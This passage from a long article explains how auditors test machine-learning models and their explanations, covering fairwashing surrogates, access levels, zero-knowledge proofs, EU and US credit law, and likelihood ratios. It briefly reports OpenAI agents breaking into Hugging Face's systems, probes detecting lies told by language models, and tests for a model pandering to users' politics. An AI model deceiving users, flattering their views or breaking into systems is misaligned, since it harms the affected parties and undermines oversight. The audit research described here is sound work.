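They made three flawed copies of each model. One underestimated the risk for a group of patients by 1 unit of log-odds, which lowers a 50% risk to 27%. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which ones were flawed. Its only tool was a calculator that could also run the model being audited on any inputs it chose. In each audit, it had to write a formula that reproduced the model and list the model's problems in a form that a program could check. Liu and Yang had decided in advance how to judge the answers.

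GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. The formulas accounted for an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, but they had a median of 128 terms.

False alarms were the main weakness. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the program could check, 655 (60%) failed the check. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail.

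| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present in the model, but smaller than the threshold | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failures described something real but trivial, such as a small step in a model made of steps. Liu and Yang sorted them into these groups only after seeing the results, so the 15% is less reliable than the 60%. On the models without a planted flaw, 21 of the 24 runs still reported at least one problem. The order of the list helped with flawed models, where the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. But the auditor doesn't know in advance whether a model is flawed, and on the unflawed ones the first item was often something the check could not find.

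A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the task found all 24 flaws, with no failed reports. It had an unfair advantage because Liu and Yang knew which kinds of flaw to look for, gave it a list of risk factors, and used the same measures in the script as in the check. GPT-6 Astra's prompt also named the three kinds of problem, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would find a kind the prompt didn't name. The planted flaws were large, too.

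Access to the weights made little difference. For the two unflawed neural networks, GPT-6 Astra's formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation with the weights and 94.7% without them. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that language models with a calculation tool audited simulated networks of up to 38,401 weights equally well whether or not they saw the weights. Both results concern a model's outputs, so they don't show that queries could distinguish between models 1 and 3 in the loan example, which make identical decisions by different steps.

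Access to the audited stroke models was also unusually broad. GPT-6 Astra received exact log-odds and could run a stroke model on many inputs with each tool call. An auditor would get far less information from a lender that returns only "approved" or "declined" and limits the number of applications.

Explanations can reduce the number of queries that such an auditor needs. *XAudit* (2022) found that the size of this reduction varies greatly in theory between types of explanation, but in its experiments every type saved a significant number of queries on average. It leaves open how an auditor should use explanations that may be wrong.

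### Surrogates that hide unfairness

Some providers explain a whole model by releasing a surrogate, a simpler model they have trained to copy its decisions. For example, a small decision tree might stand in for a neural network. The surrogate can make the original look fairer than it is, which researchers call fairwashing. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini et al., 2022) studies what an auditor can prove about fairwashing by comparing the two models' decisions.

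They measure unfairness by the difference between two groups' approval rates. Let $p_a$ be the original model's approval rate for group $a$, which is 0 or 1. Let $T_a$ be the share of its approvals in that group that the surrogate also approves, and $F_a$ the share of its refusals that the surrogate approves by mistake. The surrogate's approval rate for the group is then

$$T_a\,p_a+F_a\,(1-p_a)$$

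Write $\Delta_B$ for the gap between the groups in the original model and $\Delta_I$ for the gap in the surrogate. If $T$ and $F$ are the same for both groups, then

$$\Delta_I=(T-F)\,\Delta_B$$

An imperfect surrogate therefore understates the gap even if its builders are honest. With $T=0.9$, $F=0.1$ and a true gap of 20 percentage points, the surrogate shows a gap of only 16 points.

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that some understatement is unavoidable whenever the original model is unfair. That is a little too strong, because the proof sets the surrogate's error rates equal for the two groups, and unequal rates could happen to cancel the understatement. The full expression is

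$$\Delta_B-\Delta_I=\Delta_B(1+F_1-T_1)-(F_0-F_1)(1-p_0)-(T_0-T_1)\,p_0$$

The first term is the part that remains when the error rates are equal. The others depend on the differences between the groups' error rates, so an auditor who measures those differences can tell how much they add to the understatement. For example, compare two surrogates for the same lender:

| | Original model | Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 2 |
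|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, group 0 | 60% | 58% | 50% |
| Approval rate, group 1 | 40% | 42% | 50% |
| Agreement with the original model | | 90% | 86% |
| $T$ for groups 0 and 1 | | 90%, 90% | 80%, 95% |
| $F$ for groups 0 and 1 | | 10%, 10% | 5%, 20% |

The surrogates have nearly the same overall agreement, but surrogate 2 makes the lender look perfectly fair. The last two rows show that it does this by wrongly refusing more people in group 0 and wrongly approving more people in group 1.

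Their test, FRAUD-Detect, lists $T$, $F$, $1-F$ and $1-T$ for each group and measures how far the two lists diverge:

$$\mathrm{KL}(C_0,C_1)=\sum_i C_{0,i}\ln\frac{C_{0,i}}{C_{1,i}}$$

This is 0 for surrogate 1 and about 0.23 for surrogate 2. The test reports fairwashing if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

The theorem identifies what to measure but does not set a threshold, and the choice of threshold matters a great deal. In an experiment on data about criminal defendants, the original model had a gap of 21.4 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.2, a surrogate that closely matched the model's decisions could show no gap and still pass. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap such a surrogate could show was 10.7 points, so half of the unfairness could still be hidden. A lower threshold would catch more misleading surrogates but risk accusing honest providers whose surrogates happen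 to match the model better for one group than for the other.

An auditor using FRAUD-Detect must know each person's group and be able to run the surrogate on their details, so refusal letters alone are not enough. With that information, the auditor can also compare the groups' approval rates directly and find the 20-point gap without any explanation. The test adds evidence about whether the surrogate misrepresents the model. Both calculations may mislead if the cases come only from people who complained, who may differ from other applicants.

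All of these methods assume that the auditor sees decisions from the same system that serves the public. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that the provider usually controls the interface the auditor queries, and that the auditor cannot detect manipulation from its answers alone. They propose comparing those answers with an independent, trusted stream of decisions, which need not match them perfectly. For a lender, letters collected from real applicants could serve this purpose, even if there are too few to test the explanations. A cryptographic proof that ties each decision to one fixed model would be another way to check.

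## Access to the weights and proofs about a hidden model

An auditor who has a model's weights can run it on any input, read its activations and reproduce the provider's explanations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes a large difference to an audit. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients. Grey-box access falls between these, such as when the auditor can see the probabilities that a language model gives to possible next words. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code and documentation.

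Casper and colleagues mainly argue that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a model will behave on other inputs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model panders to its users' politics. Queries might turn up an example, but failing to find one proves little. They suggest also testing whether a classifier can tell from the model's activations if the user has said they are conservative or liberal. If it can't, that is useful evidence that the model doesn't pander, although a better classifier might succeed.

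They make a similar argument about explanations. Methods that only change inputs and watch outputs often mislead, they say, whereas white-box access allows gradient-based methods too. That part is less convincing, because Guided Backpropagation needs the weights and still did badly in the randomization tests. The weights are more valuable for checking explanations than for producing them. What an auditor needs depends on the check:

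| Check | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Recompute a LIME or SHAP explanation | Queries, plus the provider's settings and random samples |
| Recompute a gradient-based explanation | Gradients |
| Randomize the weights and compare explanations | A copy of the model whose weights the auditor can change |
| Randomize the training labels | Training data and code |
| See whether model 3 uses the postcode to select a threshold | The ability to read and change activations |
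| Confirm that the audited model makes the real decisions | A link between that model and each decision |

White-box access alone doesn't show that the model an auditor inspects is the one making the decisions. A lender could give the auditor model 1 and use model 2 for the public, and the auditor could not detect the switch from the four loan applicants' letters.

Providers often refuse white-box access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues reply that the weights need not leave the provider's servers. Auditors could run their own tests through an interface that prevents copying, or work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Such an interface is hard to design because some results, such as the products of weights and activations, might let someone reconstruct the weights.

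### Access, data and computing power

In practice, auditors get much less access. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

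Goyal and colleagues measured how much extra access helps, and whether more data or computing power can replace it. For each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to perform the audit. They varied the number of queries, the number of parameters in the probe, and how many of the audited model's layers the probe could access, starting at the output and working inwards.

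| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a response that the developer computed from a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies in a language model's replies | 4 models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |

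The number of queries and the probe size mattered most for estimating the gap between groups. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs.

Access mattered most for detecting a substituted response. Goyal and colleagues measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and probes given only the prediction stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. On average, the logit added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer probably helps because it retains information about the input that later layers discard. An auditor with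 the weights could detect a substitution without a probe by running the model on the real input and comparing the result with the response they received.

On lie detection, more data could replace some of the access. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and the hidden layer nearest the output, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Deeper layers added 0.01 or less each. How well transcripts substituted for layers varied among the four models, and for Mistral, more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

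These scores fell sharply on new kinds of lie. Probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on others. In the training examples, a system prompt told the model to deceive. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly picked up that instruction, which would be absent when a model lies for another reason. A good score on internal evidence can support a narrower claim than its label implies, as is also true of the features and circuits found inside language models.

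None of the three tasks involves checking an explanation, but the results suggest that queries should be enough to test a claim about outputs. Testing a claim about internal steps, such as the one that separates model 3 from model 1, requires access to the activations, no matter how many queries are made.

### Committing to a model without revealing it

A provider that keeps its weights secret can still prove some facts about them. It begins by publishing a commitment, a short string computed from the weights $w$ and a secret random number $r$:

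$$c=\mathrm{Commit}(w;r)$$

A commitment is hiding, meaning $c$ reveals nothing about $w$, and binding, meaning the provider cannot feasibly find different weights that match the same $c$. Once $c$ is public, the provider cannot change the model unnoticed if it has to prove its later decisions against $c$.

It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces other people that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For an applicant $x$ who received decision $y$, the statement is that the provider knows some $w$ and $r$ for which

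$$c=\mathrm{Commit}(w;r)\quad\text{and}\quad f_w(x)=y$$

The proof system must be sound, so that a provider has only a negligible chance of proving a false statement.

It may seem impossible to check a calculation without seeing it. In many systems, the provider rounds the model's numbers to integers, encodes the weights and intermediate values as polynomials, and commits to those. A correct calculation then corresponds to an equation between polynomials, which the verifier checks at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so if there are $p$ possible points, a false equation passes with probability at most

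$$\frac{d}{p}$$

With $d=10^6$ and $p=10^{76}$, this is $10^{-70}$. The provider adds random masks so that no one can learn anything about the weights from the values it reveals at the checked points. For functions such as the exponential, which are hard to express as polynomial equations, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

Commitments can link an audit to real decisions. If an auditor inspects the weights and confirms that they match the commitment $c$, a later proof shows that an applicant's decision came from the inspected model. The lender can't show model 1 to the auditor and use model 2 for the public.

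The main obstacle is cost. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, cite about 15 minutes for a full proof of one output from a language model with 13 billion parameters. Their own method takes milliseconds because it checks only a sample. The provider commits to every activation, and the verifier follows a random path from an output neuron back to the input. At each neuron $j$ on the path, the verifier checks that

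$$a_j=\phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}a_i\Big)$$

In experiments, the method detected every substitute model that behaved very differently from the real one. But its guarantee is weaker than a full proof's, and it is not zero-knowledge, because it reveals the values along the path.

Another problem with full proofs for language models, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), is that they cover an integer version of the model, while the deployed model uses floating-point numbers. On long texts the two can diverge, and an honest provider may then be unable to prove its real answer. FlashProve-Next instead checks random samples of the calculation the provider ran, and allows for rounding errors. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315.

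### Proving that the provider ran LIME correctly

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) extended these proofs from decisions to explanations. Its example is a bank that keeps its model secret and has a reason to give customers explanations they can't contest. The bank first commits to its weights. For each customer, it then issues a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the explanation correctly from the committed model.

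LIME uses random samples, so a bank could run it many times and pick the explanation it liked best. ExpProof prevents this by having the bank commit to a random number before the customer supplies a second one. The sum of the two determines the samples. The proof confirms the model's output on every sample and the weight LIME gives that sample.

The last step of LIME is to find the simple linear model that best fits those outputs. Repeating the search inside the proof would be slow, so ExpProof only checks that the answer is nearly optimal. Let $\ell(v)$ be the quantity that LIME tries to minimize, $v$ the bank's solution and $v^*$ the best one. A related problem, called the dual, gives a number $D$ that can't exceed $\ell(v^*)$. Therefore

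$$\ell(v)-\ell(v^*)\le \ell(v)-D$$

If the right-hand side is small, the bank's solution must be close to the best, and nobody has to calculate $v^*$.

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three datasets about income and credit, with 300 samples per explanation. They also tried BorderLIME, which first searches for a nearby input with the opposite decision and then explains the model there. For neural networks, the results were:

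| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The slowest version of ordinary LIME took about 1.5 minutes. That would be acceptable for a loan decision, but the networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 hidden units. Each explanation requires proofs of hundreds of outputs, so a large model would need far more computation.

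A proof that the bank ran LIME correctly does not show that LIME's output is faithful. Suppose the bank uses model 1, the income rule, and uses LIME to explain why it refused someone who earns 20,000. If LIME samples only incomes between 15,000 and 25,000, the model refuses every sample, and the best-fitting linear model gives both income and postcode a score of zero. The proof is valid, but the explanation misses the only feature that affected the decision. BorderLIME would probably avoid this error by sampling around an income near 30,000.

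A dishonest bank could also run LIME correctly and still give an unfaithful explanation. It might build a model that applies a postcode rule to realistic applications and an income rule to the odd combinations that LIME generates. LIME would then attribute the decisions to income, and every proof would pass. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't prevent a provider from training a model to produce innocent-looking explanations. They treat faithfulness, resistance to such attacks and verifiability as separate conditions, and ExpProof addresses only verifiability.

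They measured how well LIME matched their models by comparing the two on 1,000 points near each input. The proof doesn't include that measurement, so the customer doesn't receive it. A bank could in principle prove the result of such a comparison too. That would be evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model's behaviour near that input, although the result would depend on which points the bank had to use.

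The bank can support a simple reason, such as "your income was too low", without using LIME. It can prove that the committed model declines the real application and approves one that is identical except for a higher income. Those two proofs establish that income made a difference, which no proof about LIME does.

### Proving facts about many inputs

It is harder to prove that a feature made no difference, because the claim covers every value the feature could take. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, prove a claim of this type without revealing the weights. Their system, PANDA, shows that a decision stays the same for every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original:

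$$f_t(x)\le f_c(x)\quad\text{whenever}\quad \lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $c$ is the class the model chose for $x_0$ and $t$ is another class.

PANDA places straight lines above and below each nonlinear function and combines them through the layers. For example, if the input $z$ to a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, then

$$0\le\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le0.75(z+1)$$

The provider searches for good lines outside the proof, and the proof only shows that they are valid. For a network with more than 2.9 million parameters, producing a proof took 5 minutes and checking it took 10 seconds.

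In principle, a lender could fix every feature except the postcode and use similar bounds to prove that no postcode would have changed the decision. A failed attempt would not show that the postcode mattered, because the lines are approximations and the bounds may be too loose.

Auditors often want to estimate a rate, such as how often a model makes mistakes. This normally takes many evaluations, and each may be expensive if a person has to judge the output. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) presents protocols that let auditors leave most of this work to a provider they don't trust.

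The provider claims a rate. A claim within $\varepsilon_c$ of the true rate should pass, and one that is wrong by more than $\varepsilon_f$ should fail, with high probability in both cases. Claims in between can go either way. The gap between the two tolerances is

$$g=\varepsilon_f-\varepsilon_c$$

The provider evaluates on the order of $1/g^2$ cases and the auditor only about $1/g$. If $\varepsilon_c$ is 1 percentage point and $\varepsilon_f$ is 3, then $g=0.02$, so the provider evaluates about 2,500 cases and the auditor about 50, each multiplied by a constant that depends on the confidence required.

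In the simplest version, the auditor selects the cases, the provider returns a yes or no for each, and the auditor compares the average with the claimed rate. The auditor then evaluates a few randomly chosen cases and rejects the claim if any result differs from the provider's answer. The provider needs $1/g^2$ cases because the random error in an average of $m$ cases shrinks only as $1/\sqrt m$. The auditor needs fewer because the provider can shift the average by a given amount only by answering falsely in at least that share of the cases. If 1% of the answers are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

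The provider must answer before it learns which cases the auditor will check. Couteau and colleagues also give protocols that need less communication, and prove that the numbers of evaluations can't be substantially reduced.

The auditor still has to collect about $1/g^2$ cases if the applicants are real, even though it evaluates far fewer. It needs only about $1/g$ cases if a public generator produces artificial applicants. A lottery held after the provider has fixed the model could determine which applicants the generator produces. Many auditors could then reuse the provider's evaluations.

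A certificate based on generated data applies only to the generated population. If the probability of any event differs by at most $\tau$ between the generated and real populations, the overall rate can differ by at most $\tau$ too. For a group that makes up a share $\beta$ of the generated population, the rate within the group can differ by up to

$$\frac{2\tau}{\beta-\tau}$$

With $\tau=0.02$ and $\beta=0.1$, this bound is 0.5, so a generator that looks accurate overall could make a certificate about a minority group almost useless.

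Couteau and colleagues assume that the model is fixed before the audit. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found that many cryptographic schemes don't ensure this. If the provider saw the audit data before committing to a model, a proof that the hidden model did well on that data is a poor guide to its behaviour on other data. In one demonstration, a model passed with over 99% accuracy on the audit data but had less than 30% on new data from the same population. The cryptography worked correctly, but the proof covered only the audit data. Luck and colleagues judged six of nine published schemes to be at least partly vulnerable.

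For a certificate to be sound, the provider must first commit to its model. The auditor then draws new data independently of the model and its training data, and the provider proves the result last. Auditors therefore can't use public benchmarks or reuse data that the provider has already seen. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a protocol for proving a language model's results on an evaluation that the auditor chooses, and it also has the provider commit before the challenge.

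Luck and colleagues also calculate how much data is enough. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most $t$ and accepts the model if its error on $n$ new cases is at most $t+\delta$. The probability of accepting a model whose true error exceeds $t+2\delta$ is at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

With 10,000 cases and $\delta=0.02$, this is less than 0.001.

A lender could certify its explanations in the same order. It would first commit to its model and explanation method, then receive new applications, and then prove how often changing the feature cited in a refusal changed the decision. A high rate would be better evidence of faithfulness to the model's behaviour than a proof that the lender ran LIME correctly. Because the rate is an average, the lender would also have to prove the result for a particular refusal letter to support the explanation in it.

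## How much weight an explanation can bear in an audit

European and US law entitle many people to reasons for an automated decision, and both require the reasons for refusing credit to be accurate. Neither requires anyone to test a reason before the lender sends it. Regulators, courts and auditors therefore have to do the checking, often with little access to the model, and must judge how far to rely on a partial check.

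### What the law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that affect them significantly. The main judgment interpreting that phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. But the information the company later gave her included a score showing very good credit standing. The Vienna court hearing the dispute saw clear indications that this information was false, and asked the CJEU whether CK had a right to check it.

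The Vienna court's expert had listed what CK would need, including her personal data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. For the accuracy check, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to provide the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK could recompute her own score from the formula, and the other scores would help to show whether the company used that formula.

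The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it. The word "actually" makes accuracy part of the company's duty to explain. A law-firm summary, Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, adds that this duty covers any discrepancy between the real profiling and the result that CK received. But the judgment does not require the company to prove that its explanation is accurate, or require anyone else to check it before CK receives it.

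According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An authority or court that has the formula could also check the explanation against it, so this procedure may be the best opportunity for verification under the GDPR.

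Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from whoever uses a high-risk system to make a decision about them. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so it could matter most when a person makes the final decision using an AI system's output, a case the GDPR right may not cover. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not require anyone to verify the explanations, and it does not expressly mention accuracy.

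It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has no later date of its own. However, an amendment of July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group that includes credit scoring. Until then, a lender could argue that its credit model is not classified as high-risk and that Article 86 does not apply to it. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in service on that date until their design changes significantly. A bank that keeps its present credit model could therefore remain outside Article 86 after 2027.

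In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, lenders must disclose the principal reasons but need not give any particular number of them. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor).

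The CFPB (2023) applied this standard to AI in a circular. Lenders cannot choose from the reasons on a sample form if those reasons do not accurately reflect why the model refused the applicant. The CFPB also ruled out reasons so broad that they hide the specific ones. The circular is only guidance, which the CFPB can withdraw, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B.

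An accurate US notice can still be hard to test. As America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An auditor could check whether length of residence affected the decision, but the notice doesn't state a threshold. US law, too, doesn't require the reason to be tested before the notice is sent.

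### The likelihood ratio

A piece of evidence supports an explanation only if it is more probable when the explanation is faithful than when it is not. Let $F$ mean that the explanation is faithful, $\bar F$ that it is not, and $E$ the evidence. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(F\mid E)}{P(\bar F\mid E)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(\bar F)}\times\frac{P(E\mid F)}{P(E\mid\bar F)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. An auditor multiplies it by the odds before seeing the evidence to get the odds afterwards.

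Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of faithful explanations and 90% of unfaithful ones look right to a reader. An auditor also has a test that faithful explanations pass 90% of the time and unfaithful ones pass 10% of the time.

| Evidence | Probability if faithful | Probability if unfaithful | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It looks right | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
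| It looks wrong | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | 33% |
| It passes the test | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| It fails the test | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 10% |

If an explanation has a 50% chance of being faithful, finding it convincing raises that chance only to about 51%, because most unfaithful explanations are convincing too. Finding it unconvincing is more informative and lowers the chance to 33%. Human judgement could therefore help somewhat in finding explanations to investigate, but it does little to confirm that they are faithful.

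The starting odds matter as well. If the auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the explanation is faithful, the odds are 1 to 4. Passing the test raises them to 9 to 4, or about 69%. Past results for the same system can help set the starting odds. Mayne and colleagues found that 5% to 15% of language models' explanations were highly misleading. An auditor could start from that range for similar models and questions, but not for a lender with a reason to mislead.

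Real experiments can provide likelihood ratios too. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of Liu and Yang's unflawed stroke models, and in at least 69 of 72 audits of the flawed ones. A report of at least one problem therefore has a likelihood ratio between 1.10 and 1.14, which would raise the probability of a planted flaw from 50% to at most 53%.

Likelihood ratios multiply only if each new result adds information. Ten readers who find the same letter convincing do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence, because they are all responding to the same fluent text. Repeating a deterministic test on the same input also adds nothing.

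### Providers with a reason to mislead

The likelihood ratio also depends on who chose the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial contexts. In a cooperative context, such as a company working with doctors on a system for detecting skin cancer, the company wants its explanations to be as helpful as possible. In an adversarial one, such as a bank refusing a loan, the bank knows that the applicant might use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has an incentive to choose one that makes the decision hard to contest.

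Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank will usually have many explanations to choose from, because different methods and settings give different explanations of the same decision and nothing establishes which is true. Without inventing anything, the bank can run several respectable methods and send the result it likes best.

The invented test above shows how much this can matter. Suppose a bank with an unfaithful explanation can try ten alternatives, each with an independent 10% chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is

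$$1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65$$

If the bank chooses which explanation to issue because it passes, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to $0.90/0.65$, or about 1.4. A prior probability of 50% then rises to 58% instead of 90%. An auditor who sees only the chosen explanation cannot tell that it is weaker evidence.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that testing explanations does not solve the problem. At best, an examiner can check that an explanation is consistent with the decision. In more typical cases the explanation is redundant, because the examiner would do better to test the decisions directly. They conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve the law's aims in adversarial contexts. An opaque model always leaves its operator some discretion, they argue, and if society is unwilling to allow that, it should forbid such models for the decision in question.

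An explanation can be useful in an audit because it commits the bank to a claim. Bordt and colleagues give two examples of what a bank might write about a refused loan applicant. One says that his low income was relevant to the refusal, and the other that he would have received the loan if his income had been €10,000 higher. The bank can argue about what "relevant" means, but anyone who can run the model can check the €10,000 claim with one query.

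Bordt and colleagues could fairly answer that such a query tests the model and makes the explanation unnecessary. That is largely right for a regulator who wants to know whether a bank discriminates, because comparing decisions is enough. But a law that requires accurate reasons covers the reasons the bank gives as well as its model. Without a written reason, a regulator might find that the model uses postcodes but could not show that the bank had misled Mr Smith.

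If a bank had to choose its explanation method and settings before seeing an application, and then prove that it had used them, it could not try ten explanations and send the most convenient one.

### Explanations built into the model

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can read. Rudin reasoned that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that was would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. Rudin also disputed the assumption that readable models must be less accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as income or the number of missed payments.

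The case is strong for a lender that uses a short table of such features. Model 1 from the loan example is a single income rule, so anyone who can see the rule knows the reason for every decision without having to estimate it.

Madsen and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. They argue that post-hoc tools describe a model that was never trained to make explanations of its computation valid. A probe, for example, shows that information can be read from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Their own model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of named concepts just before the output. To train it, they built a pipeline that extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled over a trillion tokens of text.

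The design extends an older one, the concept bottleneck model, which first converts the input $x$ into scores for concepts $c$ and then predicts the output $y$ from those scores. No list of concepts can capture everything in the input, so later versions add a channel $u$ for the rest:

$$x\;\longrightarrow\;(c,u)\;\longrightarrow\;y$$

In Steerling-8B, the contributions to each output score add up exactly to that score. Engineers can also strengthen or weaken a concept and observe the effect, because the model uses the concept's direction in its calculation.

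Madsen and colleagues found that making models readable reduced performance by a small amount that stayed constant over a thousandfold range of computing power. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. By the researchers' measures, the concepts also became better aligned with human labels as the models grew. This is good evidence that the performance loss need not grow as models improve, but they have not yet shown that the pattern holds at the size of the most capable models.

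An exact sum of contributions can still leave the real reason out of sight, because an ordinary network computes the concept scores. Suppose a lender's model uses the formula

$$\text{approval score}=3\times\text{stability}+2\times\text{repayment record}-3$$

and approves applicants with a positive score. An applicant from postcode A has a stability of 0.2 and a repayment record of 0.9, so the approval score is $0.6+1.8-3=-0.6$. The lender explains that low financial stability led to the refusal, which is exactly what the formula shows. But the network might give everyone in postcode A a stability of 0.2 and everyone in postcode B 0.8. In postcode B, the same applicant would have had a score of 1.2 and received the loan. The explanation correctly describes the last step but misses the feature that determined the result.

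An auditor of such a model would therefore need to check what changes each concept score and how much of the output comes through the channel without named concepts. The advantage is that these questions are narrower than asking why an opaque network refused someone.

The other problem is that a readable model helps only people who have access to it. If the lender keeps model 1 secret and just sends out letters, the applicant knows no more than if the lender used a neural network. Rudin's proposal is most useful to the lender and to a regulator who can inspect the model and confirm that it makes the real decisions.

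### Explanations as hypotheses

Many practitioners treat an explanation as a suggestion of what to investigate and use other methods to check whether it is right. Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders this way when they traced Claude's replies in Russian to its training data.

An explanation can be accurate enough to guide a search without being accurate enough to settle the question. Suppose that one of a model's 24 features determined a refusal and that an auditor can test one feature at a time. Testing them in random order takes 12.5 tests on average. Now suppose the explanation names the right feature half the time. An auditor who tests that feature first and then continues at random needs an average of

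$$0.5\times1+0.5\times13=7$$

tests. A judge could not rely on an explanation that is wrong half the time, but it saves the auditor almost half the work.

The best objection is that a bad explanation can misdirect the search. In the 2022 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, saliency maps often failed to reveal a planted shortcut to people who did not already suspect it. The problem is worse in an adversarial context, because a lender that uses postcodes has an incentive to direct attention to income. If the auditor has time for only five tests and bases them all on the lender's letter, the auditor may never test for postcode.

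The auditor can deal with much of this by choosing some hypotheses without looking at the lender's explanation. For credit, these could include the hypothesis that the model relies on characteristics protected by discrimination law, or on features closely related to them. The auditor can then add hypotheses based on the explanation, but cannot use it to drop any.

### When the explanation is right and the model is wrong

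In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin write the relationship between a phenomenon, a model of it and an explanation of that model as a chain:

$$f\;\leftarrow\;h^*\;\leftarrow\;g^*$$

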